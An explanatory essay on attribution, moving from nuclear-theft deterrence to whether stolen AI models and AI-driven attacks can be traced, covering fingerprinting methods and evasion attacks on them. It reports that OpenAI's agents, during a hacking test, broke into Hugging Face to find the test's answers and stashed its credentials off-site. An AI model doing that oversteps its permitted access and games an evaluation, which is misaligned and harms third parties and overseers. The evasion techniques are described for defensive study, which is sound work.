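If an alarm would halve the chance of an explosion, an owner that cares only about avoiding punishment does better to stay silent when it thinks investigators have less than an even chance of tracing the bomb to it. A heavier penalty does not change that choice, because P cancels out. Real owners have other motives, such as avoiding embarrassment or preventing a massacre. For them, a heavier penalty strengthens the case for silence when a, the chance of being traced, is below v ÷ u, the chance of an explosion with an alarm divided by the chance without one. When a is above that ratio, a heavier penalty strengthens the case for an alarm.

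Levi treated North Korea differently for a similar reason. Levi judged that the United States was relatively good at identifying North Korean material, partly because international inspectors had collected so much information there, but relatively poor at identifying Russian or Pakistani material. So North Korea would gain little by trying to hide a theft, while Russia or Pakistan might succeed in hiding one.

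Levi proposed that the United States and its allies promise not to punish any state for reporting a theft. The promise had to be joint, because Russia would still hesitate to report if the United States forgave it and France did not. In the calculation, a credible promise removes the expected penalty for reporting, so a state no longer gains by staying silent.

A government could combine this promise with punishment for owners that conceal a theft. In theory this gives the strongest incentive to report, but Levi rejected it because outsiders could rarely establish whether the officials in charge had known, and because the threat would still make owners less willing to give access to their sites and help after an attack. Levi preferred to penalise poor security before anything went missing, for instance by making sales of nuclear technology to Russia, or of arms to Pakistan, depend on good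 security.

The historical evidence is thin. After 2001 the United States waived nuclear sanctions on Pakistan and spent about $100 million helping it secure its arsenal, but Pakistan never let American experts into its nuclear sites. After US forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011, its leaders demanded a written guarantee that the United States would never send a similar mission to seize their weapons. This case supports Litwak's general point that fear limits cooperation, although the Pakistanis feared a raid more than punishment for a theft.

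Cooperation with Russia on nuclear security continued for years after Hadley extended the warning to every state. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) says it collapsed when Russia first invaded Ukraine. Vague threats apparently don't always end cooperation, perhaps because Russian officials never thought Hadley's warning applied to them. If so, the warning also gave them no reason to improve their security.

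### Could investigators name the supplier?

All these proposals assume that investigators can trace the material to its source. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror*, a 2007 article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, calls for the best possible tracing capability, at the very least to guide the response to an attack, but doubts that a deterrent can rest on it. It therefore favours a declaratory policy that is broad in scope and ambiguous about what the United States would do.

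Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, were far more confident. They took a decade of incidents from the Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue of attacks around the world, and calculated how often the attacks had been traced to a culprit. Overall the rate was only 40 to 45 per cent, depending on how they coded the cases, but it rose with the number of deaths:

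| Attacks | Share traced to a culprit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 deaths | 40% |
| More than 100 deaths | 73% |
| 10 or more deaths, in the US or a major ally | 97% |

Lieber and Press attribute the pattern to governments spending more on finding the culprits when more people die. They expect the search after a nuclear attack to be larger than any before it.

In a policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press argue that once investigators had identified the terrorists, they could easily identify the state that armed them. Most terrorist groups have only one or two state sponsors, and a government would entrust a bomb only to a group it had worked with for years. Of the few states that sponsor terrorism, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Investigators would rely mostly on phone intercepts, informants and tips from allies, and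 less on forensics. They therefore want US officials to stop lamenting the gaps in forensics, because this encourages enemies to think they could act anonymously.

The percentages measure only the first step, tracing an attack to a group. There is no success rate for the second step, tracing the group to its supplier, because ordinary terrorists can get weapons from many places. The case for that step rests on reasoning about how sponsors behave. The figures also do not show how quickly investigators reached an answer, or whether the evidence would have justified a war. Even so, 97 per cent is high, and it suggests that a government would be unwise to count on an attack on the United States remaining anonymous.

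The main published reply to Lieber and Press, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), accepts that governments are very unlikely to give away a bomb but considers that fairly obvious. It argues that the greater danger is terrorists stealing highly enriched uranium and building a device themselves. The world had about 1.39 million kilograms of this uranium, some in countries with well-known security problems.

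The second step of the argument fails if the material was stolen. Knowing who sponsors a group helps to show who might have armed it, but not where it stole the material. The suspects then include all of the roughly two dozen countries with usable material, not just one sponsor. Forensics might narrow the list, but German police and their laboratory could trace the Augsburg pellets only to two possible makers, in different countries. In such a case, a government with a negligence doctrine would have to punish both countries, including one that had lost nothing, or neither.

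Leah adds that the supplier might be an individual acting without government approval, such as the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan.

### When theft may be an alibi

Khan led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, and his network sold enrichment technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya. Libya alone paid about $100 million. After American and British intelligence exposed the network, President Pervez Musharraf assured President Bush that Pakistani officials had not been involved. Litwak reports that many longtime observers of Pakistan were sceptical. Musharraf's account did not have to convince everyone, because the Bush administration needed Pakistan's help against al Qaeda and evidently decided not to sanction the country.

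A state that had given terrorists a bomb could claim that thieves had taken it. Levi thought it extraordinarily unlikely that the United States could determine with certainty whether a state's leaders had authorised a transfer. Circumstances might help, since a transfer during a crisis is more likely to be deliberate. But a threat that exempts theft gives every guilty government an excuse, so for North Korea, Levi would have the United States treat theft and transfer alike and retaliate on compelling evidence, even without certainty.

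Levi would limit the retaliation, though. It should spare civilians, avoid nuclear weapons and leave the regime in place, so that North Korea's leaders would still have a reason to help recover any other missing bombs. Litwak would instead warn North Korea explicitly that deliberate transfer could lead the United States to overthrow the regime by non-nuclear means. That threat is more frightening, but it depends on proving that the transfer was deliberate, which Levi thought nobody could do. The National Interest likewise argues that a credible threat requires investigators to tell theft from deliberate supply. If Levi is right about the evidence, few threats could meet that condition.

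Punishing states for theft and deliberate transfer alike can still deter transfer. Handing over a bomb makes an attack much more likely than guarding it badly does, so a state that expects punishment for any attack with its material still has good reason not to give any away. But an owner that took reasonable care and was robbed anyway could also be punished. Allison's gold standard and Levi's promise to owners that report a theft both reduce that risk. The first depends on whether the state let inspectors in, and the second on whether it raised the alarm, which outsiders can check more easily than what its leaders intended. A guilty state could fake a report of theft, but it would be naming itself as the source and prompting other governments to pursue its own clients.

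It is easier to use theft as an alibi with an AI model than with nuclear material, because copying a model leaves nothing missing and the developer keeps the server logs that hold most of the evidence of a break-in. A government could give an allied group a model trained in one of its own laboratories and announce that hackers had taken it. For the same reasons, a developer that really had been robbed might struggle to prove it.

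A rule that treated theft and transfer alike would close this loophole, but the United States would risk more under it than it did in the nuclear case, where American strategists were mostly discussing the carelessness of Russia, Pakistan and North Korea. OpenAI and Google are American companies, so if someone used a stolen copy of one of their models to attack another country, the victim could demand that Washington be held "fully accountable".

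## Can a stolen AI model be recognised as a copy?

Before anyone can hold a developer or its government to account for a stolen model, they must show that the model is a copy. This is easier when investigators have access to a suspect model than when an attack has left only traces. Their access may be black-box, meaning they can query the model as any customer could, or white-box, meaning they can inspect its weights.

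If the thief has not changed the weights, investigators who can read the file can identify it as a copy by comparing it with the original, because billions of numbers would not match by chance. But a thief can change the weights by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new examples), pruning it (removing some of the weights) or quantising it (storing the weights at lower precision). A thief can also reorder the model's internal units, which moves nearly every number in the file without changing the model's answers. A thief who offers the model only as an online service never has to show anyone the file.

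Developers therefore look for a model fingerprint, a feature that still identifies the model after such changes. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) divides fingerprints into natural ones, which the developer only has to find, and planted ones, which it has to train into the model. Either kind should be easy for the developer to read, hard for anyone else to spot, and absent from unrelated models. It should also survive changes to the model and not make the model worse.

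A developer can compare a suspected copy with its own original model. Nuclear analysts lacked this advantage, because to trace uranium to a plant they needed samples or records that the suspected state controlled.

### Four kinds of fingerprint

A developer can fingerprint a model by inventing questions with unlikely answers, training the model until it reliably gives those answers, and keeping the list private. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the question asks for the protagonist of a certain author's novel, and the author, the novel and the protagonist are all invented. A suspect model that gives the right name almost certainly descends from the fingerprinted one, because nobody else would have taught it that name. Banerjee's secret passphrase is a fingerprint of this kind with a single question and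 answer. The developer only has to question a suspect model to test it, but must have planted the fingerprint before the theft.

A developer can also search for quirks the model already has, without changing it. A computer tries many strings of text until it finds some that produce an unusual answer from this model and not from others. One scheme looks for a prefix that makes the model get common knowledge wrong, such as answering that the sun rises in the north. This works even for a model already in circulation, and again the test needs only black-box access. A match is weaker evidence, though, because an unrelated model might share the quirk. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) add in *iSeal* that anyone who can question a model can find quirks in it and then claim to own it.

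Another approach plants a statistical pattern in the model's output. After each token, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the developer trains the model to choose green ones slightly more often. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked model should produce about 100 green tokens in a 200-token answer, and a count of 147 would occur by chance only about once in 100 billion answers. Engineers first used such marks to identify text written by AI. A newer version limits the pattern to one subject, such as health, so the owner can test a suspected copy by asking it health questions.

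With white-box access, investigators can compare the weights themselves. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, take two matrices of weights, Q and K, from each of the model's first eight layers (the stages through which it passes text). A thief can disguise these matrices without changing the model's answers, by replacing Q with PQC and K with PK(C⁻¹)ᵀ, where

- P shuffles the rows of a matrix;
- C is any matrix that has an inverse, C⁻¹;
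- ᵀ means swapping rows and columns.

The thief also has to make matching changes elsewhere in the model. But when Zhang and colleagues multiply the disguised Q by the disguised K with its rows and columns swapped, C cancels out:

PQC × C⁻¹KᵀPᵀ = P(QKᵀ)Pᵀ

This is the original product with its rows and columns shuffled. Shuffling does not change a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in different directions. Zhang and colleagues use these values, along with similar values from a second product, as the fingerprint.

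Weights make a good natural fingerprint because a developer starts training from random numbers and then adjusts them. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that training does not erase the pattern of those first numbers, and that two models with different starting numbers remain distinguishable even after training on the same data in the same order. Close agreement between two models' weights therefore points to a common ancestor rather than to similar training data.

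Investigators can also feed the same text to both models and compare the numbers that pass between their layers, but this can make unrelated models look related. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, tested three such methods on 672 pairs of unrelated models. One method wrongly reported every pair as related, and the best correctly identified only 28.6 per cent as unrelated. Models that learn from similar text apparently come to represent it in similar ways. Tang and colleagues therefore measure how much each layer changes the numbers it receives, a pattern they call a computational trajectory.

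| Fingerprint | Access to the suspect | Must the owner prepare before the theft? | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret question-and-answer pairs | Black-box | Yes | The suspect descends from the marked model |
| Natural quirks | Black-box | No | The suspect shares unusual behaviour with the original |
| Statistical marks in output | Black-box | Yes | The suspect has learned the owner's secret habit |
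| Weights or internal activity | White-box | No | The two models share an ancestor |

### How many matches are enough?

Suppose that a developer has 20 secret pairs, and that an unrelated model would give the expected answer to each with probability 0.01. The chance of exactly k matches is

(number of ways to choose k pairs from 20) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ

For five matches this is 15,504 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 0.86, or about 1.33 in a million. Adding the chances of six or more brings the total to about 1.37 in a million. A developer that tests 1,000 unrelated models and accuses the owner of any model with five or more matches therefore has about a 1 in 730 chance of accusing someone falsely.

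The risk of a false alarm depends heavily on the threshold. If three matches were enough to identify a copy, each unrelated model would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly flagged, and a search through 1,000 models would produce at least one false alarm 63 per cent of the time.

The calculation assumes that matches are independent and that 0.01 is the right probability. A developer can check the second assumption by testing its questions on models it knows are unrelated. Neither assumption holds if someone has deliberately chosen questions that many models answer the same way.

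### When the thief runs the server

A threshold also has to be low enough to catch a thief who is trying to hide. Nasery and colleagues tested ten black-box schemes against a thief who has the weights, offers the model as an online service, and knows which fingerprinting scheme the owner used but not the secret questions. The thief can alter the model or its answers, but has no other model of the same quality with which to rewrite every answer; a thief who had one would have less reason to steal.

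They found four weaknesses, each shared by several schemes:

- the owner looks for an exact answer, so a slightly different one escapes;
- a model is unusually confident when it recites something it has memorised, which gives the secret answers away;
- questions found by computer search look nothing like ordinary language;
- statistical marks leak into other answers, where the thief can study them.

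The researchers built attacks on these weaknesses and measured the share of secret questions that no longer produced a match. That share was between 94 and 100 per cent for nine of the schemes, and the attacks on them mostly lowered the model's score on standard tests by less than a tenth. For the tenth scheme, which marks answers on health, the share was 65 per cent.

The difference matters more than it seems, because the owner can ask many questions. If each question is an independent trial, a stolen copy that gives the marked answer 6 per cent of the time will produce at least five matches out of 20 in only about one test in 180. A copy that does so 35 per cent of the time will reach five matches in 88 per cent of tests. This calculation suits the health scheme because Nasery and colleagues counted an answer as marked only if chance would produce it less than 1 per cent of the time. For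 this reason they considered statistical marks more promising, although a thief who worked out the subject could refuse to answer questions about it.

Evasion rates also depend on how strictly the owner checks. For the scheme with the invented novels, evasion on a Llama model fell to about 70 per cent when the owner rephrased each question four ways and accepted a single correct reply. All the tests used small chatbots with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights, so they do not show how the schemes would perform on a frontier model that reasons at length or uses tools.

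### Later methods that claim more

Xiong and colleagues designed iSeal to identify a stolen model even when the thief controls the server it runs on. A registration authority picks a random key and uses it to build an encoder, a small program that turns ordinary text into gibberish. The developer trains its model to turn the gibberish back into text. In a dispute, a judge sends newly encoded text to the suspect model, and only a copy should be able to decode it. The judge accepts an approximate answer, so changing a few words of the output does not help the thief.

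Xiong and colleagues report 100 per cent success on 12 models with up to 13 billion weights, against more than ten attacks. In one attack, a thief learned a question and answer from an earlier lawsuit and trained the model to forget them. But the attacks they call adaptive test only whether somebody could guess the key. Gibberish questions are also easy to tell from ordinary ones, the same weakness that Nasery and colleagues exploited in the searched-for quirks. After the training, one model, Mistral 7B, fell from 64 to 55 per cent on a set of language tests.

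In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask ordinary questions instead. Their method, PROSE, trains a model to phrase its conclusions on one subject, such as mathematics, using a few secret sentence structures. The owner asks 100 questions and claims a match if more than 22 conclusions use those structures. Sun and colleagues recognised the model in all 57 tests (three models under 19 conditions each), including after compression and after the answers were translated into another language and back. None of three unmarked models triggered a false alarm, but this is weak evidence, because a test that wrongly flagged one unmarked model in three would still clear all three about 30 per cent of the time.

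The sentence structures also passed to a new model trained on the marked model's answers. When only 5 per cent of its training examples were mathematical, 57 of its 100 test answers still showed the mark. This helps an owner catch people who copy a model by training on its answers (distillation), but it also means that a match does not show that anyone took the weights. Sun and colleagues assumed that the thief knew the general design but not the secret structures, and left open what a thief who worked them out could do.

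White-box methods have done better against attackers who know how they work. Zhang and colleagues trained a stolen copy of Llama 2 to escape their comparison of weights. When the copy had become much worse at predicting text, its distance from the original was still below 17, and they count anything below 24 as a match. The method was 99.6 per cent accurate on a benchmark of 65 models from seven families. They chose 24 because it gave the best result on this benchmark, which inflates the figure slightly, but accuracy stayed above 99 per cent for any threshold from 22 to 26. The method does not detect distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. When Zhang and colleagues examined a model that had inherited the weights of one model and learned from the outputs of two others, they could identify only the model whose weights it had inherited.

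Tang and colleagues compared computational trajectories among 56 models from seven families and correctly sorted all 770 pairs into related and unrelated. They also tested an attacker who knew the full method but not the 200 private texts that the owner feeds to the models. Training the copy against substitute texts did not hide it from the owner, but it reduced the similarity on those substitutes almost to the minimum, so a thief who obtained the private texts could probably defeat the test. An owner who has to reveal the private texts in one case may therefore be unable to use them again.

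None of these four groups tested recognition on a model with more than 14 billion weights, while the largest open-weight models have about a trillion. Methods that compare weights or layers should in principle work on larger models, but a thief with a larger model may be able to give up more of its ability and still have something useful.

### Three accusations of copying

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. This was the Mistral leak that RAND counted. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an internal model shared with early customers, and that an employee of one of them had released it. His confirmation was enough to identify the model because nobody had a reason to dispute it.

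Later that year a Stanford project team released Llama3-V, a model that handles images as well as text. Outsiders questioned the model and noticed that it shared unusual behaviour with MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. The team admitted that it had built on that model without giving credit, and withdrew Llama3-V. This was a breach of a licence rather than a theft, since anyone could download the original. But the black-box evidence worked as it should, because outsiders produced it, others could check it, and the team conceded.

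The third accusation came from Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), who claimed in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. Huawei denied it.

Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the weights are spread (their standard deviation) in four matrices in every layer, then compared how these four measurements change through the depth of different models. The average correlation between the curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.927, where 1 means that the shapes are identical. Most other pairs among twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also matched closely when it was undisputed that one model descended from another, including when Alibaba had rebuilt a small Qwen model with the same kind of architecture as Pangu.

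This correlation is a reason for suspicion, but not proof. The method reduces billions of weights to a few hundred numbers, and two curves that rise and fall in similar places will correlate whatever the cause. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, so the gap between a suspicious score and an ordinary one is smaller than the 0.3 to 0.7 range suggests. Twelve models are also too few to show how often unrelated ones would score above 0.9. Yoon and colleagues also argue that their fingerprint must be robust because it survived the 13 trillion tokens on which Huawei says it trained Pangu, but that assumes the accusation is true. They published under the name "Honest AGI Community", with no institution behind it. However, both companies had published their weights, so anyone could repeat the comparison or apply a better method.

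### False claims

An accuser may also lie by claiming ownership of a model that somebody else trained independently. A company could make such a false claim to damage a competitor, and a government could use one as a pretext for sanctions. False claims also weaken deterrence, for the reasons Baliga and colleagues give about blaming the wrong party.

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a judge might guard against false claims of ownership. The owner publishes a commitment to its secret questions, a short code that fixes the questions without revealing them, with a date that anyone can verify. In a dispute, the judge checks that the owner's model and the accused's model both give the expected answers, that the commitment matches the questions, and that it is older than any commitment by the accused.

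Liu and colleagues then showed how to cheat this procedure, using image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and the same changes often fool classifiers that other people trained. A dishonest accuser can therefore register a set of altered pictures that almost any classifier will mislabel. Checking the date of the commitment doesn't prevent this, because the pictures also fool models trained after they were registered. The attack succeeded against all five schemes they tried and against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

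Language models can also be made to look like copies when they are not. Zhang and colleagues took a method that compares how two models process a chosen text. They searched for a text that would make Llama 2 look related to Qwen1.5, which Alibaba had trained independently. After 100 rounds, the measured similarity had risen from 28 to 95 per cent. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes how a dishonest accuser could generate a fingerprint that also fits other people's models, register it, and then use it to claim that one of those models is a copy. It proposes targeted fingerprints, which are harder to misuse, although Zhang and colleagues think that a determined accuser could still produce one that fits an unrelated model.

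Comparing only the weights involves no questions for the accuser to choose. But it does not show who copied whom, because the distance between two models is the same in both directions. A thief could publish the stolen model first and accuse the real owner, unless the owner had already registered a commitment.

### Persuading a court or a foreign government

When a developer claims that a model is a stolen copy because it knew the answers to the developer's secret questions, a judge needs evidence that the secret is older than the model and that the developer did not choose it to fit other models. Liu and colleagues' commitments can show that the secret is older. To keep the developer from choosing the secret, Xiong and colleagues have an authority choose the key and the test texts, and the judge run the test. A judge should also try the same questions on a range of independent models and,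 before hearing any claim, fix the number of matches required. Liu and colleagues warn that setting this number from innocent models alone makes false claims easy, while setting it from known copies alone can let thieves escape detection.

Researchers disagree about whether the judge should inspect the weights. Zhang and colleagues think a trusted examiner needs temporary access to both models to produce definitive proof. Xiong and colleagues object that a dishonest accuser could bring a claim just to obtain a competitor's weights. An examiner who keeps the files from both sides would largely meet that objection, if the two could agree on one.

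Governments that distrust each other would struggle to agree that a stolen model is a copy. Xiong and colleagues assume that the judge and the registration authority are honest, but Beijing has little reason to accept a registry run from Washington, or Washington one run from Beijing. A registry that held every developer's keys would also be an attractive target for the intelligence services that steal models. Publishing commitments openly removes the need to trust anyone about dates, and scientists from several countries could draw the test questions at random and run the test together. Even so, the countries could agree on the results and still dispute the conclusion, as happened with the Ruse uranium.

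A government could keep a stolen model from being recognised by never letting outsiders query it. An intelligence service that runs the copy only on its own computers has no website for investigators to test, and no court can order it to hand over the model file.

Even undisputed proof that a model is a copy does not show how it got out. The leaked Mistral model would have had the same fingerprint if hackers had broken into the company and taken it.

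## Can an attack be traced to the AI model behind it?

After an attack, the victim often has only what the attacker left behind, such as server logs, commands, scraps of code or the text of a phishing email. It cannot test the model or inspect its weights, and it does not know what instructions the attacker gave. It may not even know that the attacker used AI. According to *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026), the United States has no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities or on ordinary methods.

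Most model fingerprints are useless for tracing an attack because checking them requires access to the suspect model. Statistical marks in a model's output don't require that access, but commands have little room for a hidden pattern. A command that lists the files in a folder, for example, is the same whichever model writes it.

### A proof that tracing can fail

Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) argue in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* that investigators often cannot trace output to a model, even in principle. They use formal language theory, in which a language is a set of strings, and treat everything a model could write as its language. If two models could each have written every string in a sample, the sample alone cannot show which of them did.

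They define success using a test that Mark Gold proposed in 1967. An investigator sees an endless stream of one model's outputs and names a suspect after each output. Every string the model can write eventually appears in the stream. The investigator succeeds if, from some point on, the answer is right and never changes. A set of models counts as identifiable only if a single method succeeds for every model in the set, whatever order the outputs arrive in.

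Cebrian and colleagues think fine-tuning makes it difficult to trace outputs to a particular model, since someone could in principle train another model to produce exactly the outputs that investigators have found. To see the difficulty, suppose that models can write only the letter x. One model can write strings of any length, and each of the others has a maximum, such as 50 letters. An investigator who has seen strings of up to 50 letters cannot tell whether they came from the unlimited model or the one that stops at 50. A string of 51 letters would rule out the model that stops at 50, but not the one that stops at 51.

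They reach four results:

| Candidate models | How the models differ | Can investigators always identify the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many | In which strings they can write | No |
| Infinitely many | Also in how likely each string is | No |
| A finite number | In which strings they can write | Yes |
| A finite number | Only in how likely each string is | No, even with two models |

Investigators can succeed in the third case because, for each model, a finite set of strings is enough to rule out every candidate that can write a smaller range of strings. They need a complete list of suspects, and the suspects must differ in what they can write.

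The fourth result is new. Cebrian and colleagues describe two models that can both write any string of x's. The first writes "x" and "xx" 37.5 per cent of the time each, while the second writes "x" 62.5 per cent of the time and "xx" 12.5 per cent. Gold's test allows outputs to arrive in any order and with any frequency, so an adversary could present either model's outputs as "x", "xx", "xxx" and so on, making the two streams identical.

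### How far the proof applies

The two models in that example are easy to tell apart if an investigator sees their outputs at the rates the models naturally produce them. The first model writes a string of even length half the time, and the second does so one time in six. An investigator who collects 20 outputs and names the first model if at least seven have even length will be wrong less than 6 per cent of the time. With 100 outputs and a threshold of 32, the error rate falls below 1 in 5,000. Cebrian and colleagues accept that natural samples could reveal such differences.

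The paper presents its setting as the most favourable one for investigators because it supplies unlimited data. But the setting also lets an adversary hide how often a model writes each string. As the paper points out, someone can make a large language model write almost anything, so models differ mainly in what they tend to write. The proof therefore leaves out these frequencies, which would be the most useful evidence in practice.

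Attackers can also remove some of the evidence of which model they used. They can choose which outputs to use, have a second model rewrite them, or combine several models in one attack. This is easy with a few pieces of propaganda but harder when agents take thousands of actions over a weekend. The frequencies in a model's output also depend on the attacker's instructions, which the victim usually does not have. So the proof rules out a tracing method that always works, but not one that often works.

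The number of suspects still matters when the evidence falls short of certainty. Suppose that every candidate is equally likely at the start, and that the evidence fits one model 50 times better than it fits any other. With ten candidates, the chance that this model is the source is

50 ÷ (50 + 9) = 85 per cent

With 1,000 candidates, the same evidence gives only

50 ÷ (50 + 999) = 5 per cent

Cebrian and colleagues estimate how quickly the number of candidates is growing. Stanford's Ecosystem Graphs project, a database of AI releases, held 359 language models and 112 datasets in January 2025. They assume that anyone could fine-tune any open-weight model on any one of the datasets, which gives

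candidates = C + O × (1 + D)

where

- C is the number of closed models;
- O is the number of open-weight models;
- D is the number of datasets.

This total passed 30,000 by 2025 and had been doubling about every six months. If people can combine two datasets, the total is around a million and doubles about every 4.3 months. If they can combine three, it approaches ten million and doubles about every 3.4 months.

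Nearly all of these models are hypothetical. The 359 listed models are about 1 per cent of even the smallest total. Many variants also share an ancestor, and to hold a developer responsible, investigators only need to know whose model the attacker started from. An attack that requires advanced skills would narrow the list further, though by less as open-weight models improve.

Cebrian and colleagues also calculate how long it would take to check a text against every known model by working out how likely each model was to write it. For a text of 100,000 tokens they get 1.3 seconds on Frontier, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, though they say the real time would be several times longer. Checking everything that Americans generate with AI in a year would take about 200 years. That would make mass surveillance impractical, but an investigator would only need to check text from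 one attack. A bigger obstacle is that the check requires the weights of every suspected model. Only the developers could run it for closed models, and nobody could run it for a model whose existence is secret.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

An attack in July 2026 tested these ideas. On 16 July, the model-sharing website Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events.

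By then the company had a timeline of the attack, knew which credentials the agents had touched, and could separate real damage from decoys. It had also worked out that the agents seemed to run on software designed for security research. But it did not know which model powered them, and suggested it was either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without any.

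Neither guess was right. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking abilities, and they had gone to Hugging Face looking for the answers to the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but the main one was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a reference library of every published model would not have contained it. Gold's test also assumes that a single source wrote everything, but this attack involved two models.

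OpenAI later published a technical report that shows how the two companies made the connection:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model the attacker used |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face |
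| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and contacts Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Hugging Face replies that it has already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion |
| 20 July | Hugging Face adds that the name of an OpenAI server, and the same outside account, appear in its own findings |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

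Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew up a similar timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Willison dates OpenAI's first contact to 16 July instead of 17 July, but also reports that OpenAI realised what had happened when Hugging Face said the credentials had already stopped working.

The same credentials appeared in OpenAI's records of its own agents and Hugging Face's records of the intrusion. That match made the connection, not anyone recognising the model's style or methods. Hugging Face had one clue that pointed to OpenAI, the server name, and might eventually have followed it up. But that ordinary network trace would have identified the company running the server, whatever model the agents were using.

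Provider logs are good evidence only if someone reads them and knows what to compare them with. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious behaviour by its agents on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. The Hugging Face intrusion ended on 13 July, but OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only a week later, after Hugging Face's announcement and a fresh alert.

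This was still an unusually easy case to trace. The developer was running the model on its own computers, had kept records, and was willing to contact the victim and publicly admit responsibility. The two companies were also on good terms, and Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its help.

The gap between 16 and 21 July could have been dangerous if other parties had been involved. The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, argued that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A government under pressure to respond in those five days would have known that an AI had attacked an important company, but not whose AI it was.

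### A campaign that the provider caught

In November 2025 Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a campaign that the company's threat intelligence team had identified and stopped without needing a victim to alert it. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude, Anthropic's model, to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work on its own, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss.

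The attackers were using Claude as customers, so Anthropic could see their requests on its own servers and knew which model was behind the attack. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that the company banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies.

Egan and Nie conclude that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it happened on Anthropic's own platform. The company cannot monitor attacks that use other developers' services, and nobody can monitor an open-weight model that attackers run on their own machines. Providers of hosted services can still see a good deal of crime. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse.

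Attackers who rent an AI model from a developer that monitors its customers are much more likely to appear in public reports than those who run their own copy. The known cases therefore probably make tracing look easier than it is.

### What each level of access yields

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies investigations of AI systems by what the investigator can access. Between white-box and black-box access, it adds a grey-box level for investigators who have records of a model in use but not its weights. The black-box level includes investigators who can query the model and those with less access, such as only its past outputs.

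| Access | Typical investigator | Evidence within reach | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The developer | Weights, training data, saved versions of the model and its logs | A detailed account of the cause, with high confidence |
| Grey-box | A company using another firm's model | Prompts, logs and records of the agent's actions | A partial reconstruction, with medium confidence |
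| Black-box | A regulator or outside response team | Inputs, outputs and their timing | A description of behaviour, with low confidence |

Hugging Face's investigation fits more than one row of the table. The company began with its own platform's logs, but while stopping the intrusion it recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had been using. This gave it much of what a grey-box investigator would have. The later reconstruction, which Schneier quotes, covers about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 groups. Even with this better access, Hugging Face learned what the agents had done but not which model they were running.

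Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, explain why more logs may not close that gap. They listed the traces that an AI system leaves during its life and judged whether existing forensic methods could use them to answer particular questions. Established methods can show what actions an AI took, but investigators would need new techniques to link those actions to a user's instructions or to establish whether the model was stolen. They advise investigators to begin with ordinary documents and logs and to examine the model itself only as a last resort. They note that if investigators cannot access the model, the provider's usage and billing records may be the only evidence left.

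Those records may not exist, and other evidence disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how fast they vanish. The contents of a chip's memory may last only as long as a single request, and the full text the model received is lost unless someone logged it. Weights and training data last longest and are often the best evidence of a cause, but they usually stay with the developer, so the party harmed is often the least able to get the evidence that would explain the harm.

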